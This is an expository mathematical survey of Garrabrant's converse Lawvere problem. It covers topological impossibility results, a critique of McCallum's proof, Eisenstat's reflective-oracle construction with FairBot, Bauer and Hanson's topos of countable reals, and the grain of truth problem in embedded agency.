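Armstrong's proof about countable unions of manifolds covers every space that is both σ-compact and Fréchet–Urysohn, including the spaces in Simmons's third theorem. A space is σ-compact if it is a union of countably many compact sets. It is Fréchet–Urysohn if every point in the closure of a set is a limit of some sequence in that set. Every metric space is Fréchet–Urysohn. Every locally compact Polish space has both properties, as do the rational numbers, which are not Polish.

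Armstrong first assumes that X is normal and Hausdorff, so continuous functions on closed subsets can be extended to all of X. If every point of X is isolated, Cantor's argument applies. Otherwise some sequence of distinct points y₁, y₂, … converges to another point y. Let Y be the sequence together with y. A continuous function from Y to [0,1] is a convergent sequence of numbers in [0,1] together with its limit, and each such function extends to X. Restricting functions from X to Y would therefore turn a continuous surjection from X onto [0,1]^X into one from X onto [0,1]^Y.

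The space [0,1]^Y is a complete metric space, and no compact subset of it contains a ball. This is because changing the value of the function at a ball's centre by a small fixed amount, at one y_n at a time, gives infinitely many functions in the ball that are at least that far apart, and no compact set can contain all of them. X is a union of countably many compact sets, and their images in [0,1]^Y are compact, so none of the images contains a ball. By Baire's category theorem, countably many closed sets that contain no ball cannot fill a complete metric space, so some function on Y is not in the image of X.

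Armstrong drops the assumption of normality by using the supposed surjection. The function space is normal in this case, so one can extend functions there and pull them back to X.

Armstrong's theorem also lets us rule out every locally compact metrizable space X. Such a space splits into disjoint open pieces, each of them σ-compact. By the theorem, each piece has a continuous function that no agent in that piece carries out there. Together these functions form one continuous policy on X. Every agent belongs to some piece and differs from the policy on that piece, so no agent carries it out. Since a metrizable space is exponentiable only if it is locally compact, no metrizable space solves the original problem with the exponential topology.

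Mennen left the table version open for Polish spaces that are not locally compact, such as an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, but the diagonal test settles it. Armstrong's theorem covers the σ-compact ones, so suppose X is Polish but not σ-compact. Let B be the space of infinite sequences of natural numbers, where two sequences are close if they share a long beginning. By classical theorems, X is a continuous image of B and contains a closed copy of B.

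Suppose a table h on X has every continuous function as a row. Let k(a, b) be the entry of h whose row is the image of a in X and whose column is the copy of b in X. Every continuous function on B extends from the copy to X, so it appears as a row of k. But B has enough closed-and-open sets to build a continuous function, taking only the values 0 and 1, that differs from k(a, a) at every a. This function cannot be a row of k, so no Polish space has such a table.

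These arguments do not reach non-metrizable spaces in general, and for the table version they also leave some metrizable spaces that are not Polish.

### McCallum's claim about every space

Besides giving the construction with two topologies, McCallum claims in Theorem 3.1 that for any topological space A, if [0,1]^A has an exponential topology, then there is no continuous surjection from A onto [0,1]^A. This would settle Garrabrant's question if the proof worked.

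The proof uses reverse mathematics, the study of which axioms a theorem needs. Tanaka (2025), in *Part 6. Reverse Mathematics*, explains that many theorems are either provable in a weak system called RCA₀ or equivalent, over RCA₀, to one of a few stronger systems. For McCallum's purposes, a model of RCA₀ is a collection of sets of natural numbers that contains every set a computer could produce from its members. The next system, WKL₀, adds the axiom that every infinite tree of finite strings of 0s and 1s has an infinite branch. This axiom can fail in a model of RCA₀ because some infinite computable trees have no computable infinite branch.

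McCallum argues as follows.

1. Suppose a space A and a surjection q exist. Use set theory to replace them with a pair that has the same properties and lies in a small structure.
2. Choose a model S of RCA₀ that contains a code for this structure but does not satisfy WKL₀.
3. Following Theorem IV.7.7 in Stephen Simpson's book *Subsystems of Second Order Arithmetic*, construct in S a continuous map from [0,1] to itself that has no fixed point in S.
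4. Lawvere's proof is constructive, so the surjection should give this map a fixed point in S, a contradiction.

Step 3 is impossible. RCA₀ proves the intermediate value theorem (Theorem II.6.6 in the same book), which implies the one-dimensional Brouwer theorem. *The Countable Reals* (2024) also notes that each theorem can be derived from the other.

If a continuous map g from [0,1] to itself has a code in S, then S must contain a fixed point of g. If g(x) = x at some rational x, that x is in S. If not, g(x) − x is nonzero at every rational, so we can find its sign there by computing it precisely enough. We can then repeatedly halve [0,1], always keeping a half where the sign changes. These halves shrink to a fixed point that is computable from the code of g, so it belongs to S.

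McCallum needs the equivalence between WKL₀ and Brouwer's theorem for the square. A computable map from the square to itself may lack a computable fixed point, but every computable map from [0,1] to itself has one.

In one dimension, however, no algorithm can find a fixed point from a description of g in every case. The maps g_t show why there is no such uniform method. Given g_0, the algorithm must give an approximate answer after reading only part of the description. A shift up or down that is too small to show in that part can then move the only fixed point far from the answer. Lawvere's proof doesn't supply a uniform method either, because it needs an agent p with the policy g∘d and gives no way to find one. If we could choose p continuously, Eisenstat's argument would apply. Without such a choice, the lack of a uniform method gives no contradiction.

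McCallum also can't simply switch to the square. A continuous function from A to the square is a pair of continuous functions from A to [0,1]. The surjection q provides an agent for each function separately, but Lawvere's proof would need a single agent for each pair. Even if a space had such agents, step 4 would need more work. McCallum writes that "there should be no difficulty" in finding the fixed point inside S, but does not show that the agent that Lawvere's proof requires lies in the small structure.

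### The status of the question

McCallum's theorem might still be true, but its proof does not establish it. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* does not settle the matter. The March 2025 edition mentions McCallum's paper as an example of deriving Brouwer's theorem from Lawvere's. The 2026 edition states the conditions on the two topologies more carefully and mentions an "obstruction" to a direct surjection, but does not reproduce or assess the proof.

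Neither that edition nor the comments under Garrabrant's post give a later solution, so the general topological question appears to be open as of December 2026.

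## The case for asking about computation instead of topology

A theory of agents that observe one another needs many policies, which should include some that refer to other agents' responses, such as "do to y whatever y does to itself". Garrabrant asked for a topological space that supplies these policies. In November 2017 Sam Eisenstat showed that programs can also supply them if they share a suitable oracle, and found this just as satisfying as a topological space for the study of agents. Eisenstat was also answering a stronger question that Garrabrant had asked the month before.

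### FairBot

Garrabrant (2017), in *The Ubiquitous Converse Lawvere Problem*, asks for a ubiquitous map, a continuous map f from X to [0,1]^X that agrees at some point with every continuous map g from X to [0,1]^X. We can think of g as a rule that assigns a policy to each agent. If f is ubiquitous, for every such rule some agent already has the policy the rule assigns to it. A rule may assign every agent the same policy, so every ubiquitous map is onto, and the impossibility results for surjections apply to ubiquitous maps.

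The motivation is the open-source prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents read each other's source code and then cooperate or defect. Let f(x)(y) be the probability that agent x cooperates with agent y. Garrabrant wants a FairBot, an agent that cooperates with each opponent exactly as often as that opponent cooperates with it.

A continuous surjection f almost gives a FairBot. For any fixed agent a, the function y ↦ f(y)(a) is continuous, so it is the policy of some agent b. But b treats y the way y treats a, and to be a FairBot, b would have to treat y the way y treats b. Let g(x)(y) = f(y)(x), the rule "treat each opponent as it treats you". If f is ubiquitous, some agent x has f(x) = g(x), so f(x)(y) = f(y)(x) for every y, and x is a FairBot.

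The same argument with g(x)(y) = 1 − f(y)(x) gives an UnfairBot, which cooperates with the same probability that its opponent defects. Suppose FairBot cooperates with UnfairBot with probability p. Then UnfairBot must also cooperate with probability p to satisfy FairBot's rule, and with probability 1 − p to satisfy its own, so p = 1/2. If agents had to cooperate or defect outright, no pair of moves would satisfy both rules.

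When FairBot plays itself, its rule requires only that p = p, so two FairBots could defect against each other every time without breaking it. The programs that search for proofs about each other do better here, because Löb's theorem guarantees that they cooperate. They are less exact in other games, since a program can fail to find a proof about an opponent that does cooperate.

### Matching Pennies and reflective oracles

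The comment about Matching Pennies under Garrabrant's original post is an objection to the whole topological approach. Continuous policies can come close to the best reply, but a theory of rational agents should ideally include an agent that plays it exactly, and X may not contain one.

Reflective oracles remove this difficulty for programs. As jessicata (2015) describes them in *Forum Digest*, a program can query the oracle about whether a machine M returns 1 with probability greater than p, and M can query the same oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any probabilities.

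The random answers prevent paradoxes. A program can query the oracle about whether its own probability of returning 1 is above 1/2, then return 0 on a yes and 1 on a no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would never return 1, so the answer would be wrong. If it always answered no, the program would always return 1, and the answer would again be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle may randomize.

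In Matching Pennies, the player who wants the coins to match can ask the oracle whether the opponent shows heads with probability above 1/2, then show heads on a yes and tails on a no. This is an exact best reply to every opponent, because at 1/2 both choices are equally good. Suppose the opponent asks the same question about the first player, but shows tails on a yes and heads on a no. If the opponent showed heads with probability above 1/2, the first player would always show heads, so the opponent would always show tails, which is a contradiction. A probability below 1/2 is ruled out in the same way. The opponent therefore shows heads exactly half the time, and by similar reasoning so does the first player. The oracle has to answer each query with a fair coin flip, which gives the game's only Nash equilibrium.

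The method works for any choice between two actions. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, point out that estimating each action's value isn't enough, because no finite precision can confirm a tie. For actions with values u and v between 0 and 1, their agent instead constructs a program that returns 1 with probability (u − v + 1)/2 and queries whether that probability is above 1/2. The answer always selects a best action.

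Randomizing at ties therefore fully answers the objection for programs with a reflective oracle, but it doesn't help with a topological space X, whose policies are still continuous functions. It also means that the oracle, rather than the agents, determines how they behave at a tie.

### Eisenstat's theorems

Eisenstat takes X to be the natural numbers, where each number is the code of a program that may flip coins and query a fixed reflective oracle. A function g from the natural numbers to [0,1] is oracle-computable if some such program, given n, halts with probability 1 and returns 1 with probability g(n) and 0 otherwise.

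Eisenstat's Theorem 1 is that for any reflective oracle, there is an oracle-computable table f(i)(n) whose rows include every oracle-computable function from the natural numbers to [0,1]. This is Garrabrant's requirement with "continuous" replaced by "oracle-computable".

Ordinary computation has no such table. If a program that always halts could list all the computable functions from numbers to numbers, we could add 1 to each diagonal entry and get a computable function that is missing from the list. This argument doesn't rule out Turing's universal machine because some of the programs it runs never halt, so its table, unlike Eisenstat's, can have missing entries, including on the diagonal.

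The main step is the totalizing lemma, which turns any program i into a program τ(i) that halts with probability 1. On every input, τ(i) is at least as likely as i to return 0 and at least as likely to return 1. The definition of the oracle must now cover programs that might not halt. Eisenstat requires the oracle to answer yes if i returns 1 with probability above p and no if i returns 0 with probability above 1 − p, and lets it answer any way in all other cases.

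The program τ(i) does a binary search on the probability that i returns 1.

1. Start with the interval from 0 to 1.
2. Query whether the probability is above the midpoint, and flip a fair coin.
3. On heads, stop and return 1 if the answer was yes, or 0 if it was no.
4. On tails, keep the upper half of the interval if the answer was yes, or the lower half if it was no, and go back to step 2.

Suppose i returns 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.7. The answer to the first query, at 1/2, is no, so τ(i) returns 0 with probability 1/2 in the first round. The answer at 1/4 is yes, which adds 1/4 to the probability of returning 1. The answers at 3/8 and 5/16 are no, and the answer at 9/32 is yes, which adds 1/32. The total probability of returning 1 approaches 0.3 because the queries produce its binary digits. The search makes two queries on average. If the probability is exactly 1/2,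 the answer to the first query is random, but either answer leads to a total of 1/2.

τ(i) never runs i. It only queries the oracle about i, so it halts even if i would run forever. If i already halts with probability 1, its probabilities of returning 0 and 1 add up to 1, so τ(i) can't exceed either of them and must match both. Row i of the table is the behaviour of τ(i), and Theorem 1 follows.

The step function, which rules out every discrete space in the topological version, doesn't rule out the table either. A program can try to compute this function, which is 1 where the diagonal is below 1/2 and 0 elsewhere, by querying the oracle about each diagonal entry. But when it queries its own entry, it gets a random answer and returns 1 with probability 1/2, so it computes a slightly different function and there is no contradiction.

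Eisenstat also proves that the table is ubiquitous. Let e be any oracle-computable rule that assigns a policy e(i) to each program i. Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets a program use its own source code, gives a program i that carries out e(i). This program always halts, so τ(i) behaves exactly like it, and f(i) = e(i).

FairBot is now a concrete program that reads its opponent's code n, looks up its own code i, and runs τ(n) on i. If it ran n directly, a game between two copies would never end, since each would simulate the other simulating it. With τ(n) the game ends, but the result depends on the oracle. FairBot does whatever the oracle's answers imply it does against itself, and there are reflective oracles whose answers imply cooperation and others whose answers imply defection.

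### What the change of question costs

Eisenstat says that both topological questions remain open. Programs provide one of the two things Garrabrant wanted from continuity, because any oracle-computable function of another agent's responses is again a policy. They don't provide the other, that similar agents should have similar policies, because programs with consecutive numbers, such as 1000 and 1001, may have nothing in common.

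The computable version does imply Brouwer's theorem in every dimension. Given a continuous map h from the cube [0,1]^m to itself, Eisenstat first takes an ordinary oracle that records, for each box with rational corners, which rational intervals contain each coordinate of h on that box. A program can compute h from this record. Eisenstat then builds a reflective oracle on top of it and applies Lawvere's proof. The proof needs a single agent for each list of m functions. This requirement kept McCallum's argument from extending from the interval to the square, but programs meet it easily because one number can encode m programs.

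As Eisenstat notes, the derivation is circular. The proof that reflective oracles exist uses Kakutani's extension of Brouwer's theorem. It maps each possible oracle to the set of oracles whose answers would be correct about programs that use the first one. A reflective oracle is a fixed point of this map. So the derivation shows how the two theorems are related, but it isn't a new proof of Brouwer's.

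Eisenstat also worked with a class of computable functions without constructing the cartesian closed category that Lawvere's theorem requires. Eisenstat expected that something like the effective topos, a universe of sets in which every function is computable, could serve as that category.

### A universe with countably many reals

Andrej Bauer and James Hanson have since built a topos that has the surjection. In *The Countable Reals*, first released in 2024 and revised in December 2026, the natural numbers map onto the real numbers, and also onto the set [0,1]^ℕ of all sequences in [0,1]. (ℕ is the set of natural numbers.)

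Bauer and Hanson (2026) explain in *Topology in the topos of countable reals* that the reals are uncountable inside the effective topos because, although there are only countably many computable reals, no computable list contains them all. Adding an oracle that lists them doesn't help, because the resulting topos satisfies the axiom of countable choice, which allows infinitely many choices in a row. With that axiom, Cantor's original proof that the reals are uncountable works.

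That proof takes a list of reals a₁, a₂, … and builds a shrinking sequence of intervals, each of which avoids the next number on the list. Each stage has a left and a right interval to choose from, and if a_n lies near the middle, both avoid it. A program that is given only approximations to a_n takes whichever interval it can first confirm avoids a_n. Its choice, and therefore the real number it produces, may depend on which approximations to a_n it is given.

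Joseph Miller's construction uses this dependence. An oracle can present a sequence of reals by listing their binary digits, but some reals have two binary expansions (1/2 is both 0.1000… and 0.0111…), so one sequence can have many oracles. Miller counts a program as computing a real from a sequence only if it computes the same real from every oracle for that sequence, which Cantor's procedure may not do.

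Miller proved that there is a sequence μ of reals in [0,1] such that, whenever program n computes a real in [0,1] from μ in this sense, that real is μ(n). So any real in [0,1] that a program computes from μ is already in μ.

The proof again uses a fixed point. For a sequence a and a program n, take the smallest closed interval that contains every value the program might be computing, over all the oracles for a. If the program computes a single real from a, the interval is just that point. If the program runs forever without output, the interval is all of [0,1]. Miller needs a sequence μ whose nth term lies in the interval for μ and program n. An extension of Kakutani's theorem to the infinite-dimensional cube [0,1]^ℕ provides one. Both μ and a reflective oracle must give correct answers about programs that consult them, and both have some freedom where the programs don't determine the answer.

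In the topos of *The Countable Reals*, a statement holds if a single program provides evidence for it given any oracle for μ. To show that μ reaches every real in [0,1], the program has to take a description of a real x and return a position where x occurs in μ. The description is the number n of a program that computes x from μ, and x occurs at position n, so returning n is enough.

If program m computes a sequence, an ordinary computable function ℓ gives, for each n, a position ℓ(m, n) in μ that holds the sequence's nth term. The table with entries μ(ℓ(m, n)) therefore contains every sequence in [0,1] as a row. With X = ℕ, the map from each m to row m is the surjection from X onto [0,1]^X that Garrabrant asked for. The recursion theorem also makes this map ubiquitous, by the same argument as for Eisenstat's table.

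By Lawvere's theorem, every map from [0,1] to itself in this topos has a fixed point. Since a sequence in [0,1] can be split into m sequences, or into infinitely many, the same holds for every cube [0,1]^m and for [0,1]^ℕ. The construction also passes the circle test. The circle is countable in the topos, but the set of sequences of points on the circle is not, because a rotation has no fixed point.

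The topos has no step functions either. If some function on the reals had a jump, we could use it to decide whether any two reals are equal, and Cantor's proof would work again. Bauer and Hanson leave open whether every function on the reals in the topos is continuous.

None of this gives a topological space that solves the original problem. Eisenstat's construction and Bauer and Hanson's both use the natural numbers as X, and no topology on the natural numbers can work. Every constant function on a topological space is continuous, and there are uncountably many constants in [0,1], so a countable X has too few points to map onto them all. The two constructions avoid this because they admit only the constants that a program can compute from the oracle. The fixed point theorem in the topos is likewise about the maps of the topos, and Bauer and Hanson need a Brouwer-type theorem in ordinary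 mathematics to build the topos.

### Embedded agents and the grain of truth

The problem belongs to a wider programme at MIRI, described in *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), on agents that are part of the world they reason about. In standard models, the agent is outside that world. For example, AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, considers every computable environment but is not itself computable, so no environment it considers can contain a copy of it.

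An agent inside the world can make its own model of the world false. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone mapping a road that is still being built, while the builders look at the map and build the road somewhere else. The same problem arises in games whenever players predict each other and try to win. Reflective oracles handle it by randomizing, and they let an agent reason about other agents the same way it reasons about the rest of the environment.

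In game theory this is the grain of truth problem, which Kalai and Lehrer posed in 1993. A player who learns by Bayes' rule has to start by giving positive probability to what the other players actually do. The task is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best strategies for players who are uncertain which members of the class they face. As in Garrabrant's problem, reasoning about the class must not lead outside it.

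Wyeth and colleagues solve it with the class of strategies that programs can compute given a reflective oracle. This class contains every computable strategy. It also contains a mixture that gives positive weight to each strategy in the class. A player can use this mixture as initial beliefs, and the class contains a best reply to those beliefs. In a known repeated game, Bayesian players with such beliefs eventually play approximately like a Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, if they care almost only about the current round, they end up showing heads about half the time.

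Players can converge even without knowing the game. Wyeth and colleagues get this result with Thompson sampling, in which a player picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then picks again. The probability that each player's strategy is within any fixed margin of a best reply approaches 1. These strategies can be limit-computable, meaning a program can produce guesses that converge to the right probabilities, though there may be no way to compute how close a given guess is.

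Relying on ties may seem fragile, because Foster and Young showed in 2001 that exact ties almost never happen if we add small random amounts to the payoffs in a game like Matching Pennies. Rational players then don't randomize, and they fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their setting doesn't allow arbitrary real perturbations. The players' beliefs also include programs that sometimes fail to halt, and the oracle fills in the missing probabilities, which gives it enough freedom to make two actions exactly equal in value. This defends the theorem, but it also shows that the oracle does much of the coordination.

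The oracle has other weaknesses as a model of real agents. Demski and Garrabrant object that agents with reflective oracles have unlimited processing power and know every consequence of their beliefs, whereas an embedded agent is smaller than its world. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that all players use the same oracle, though they suggest it might suit members of a common culture. Without that assumption, two copies of FairBot playing each other could use different reflective oracles, and one could cooperate while the other defected.
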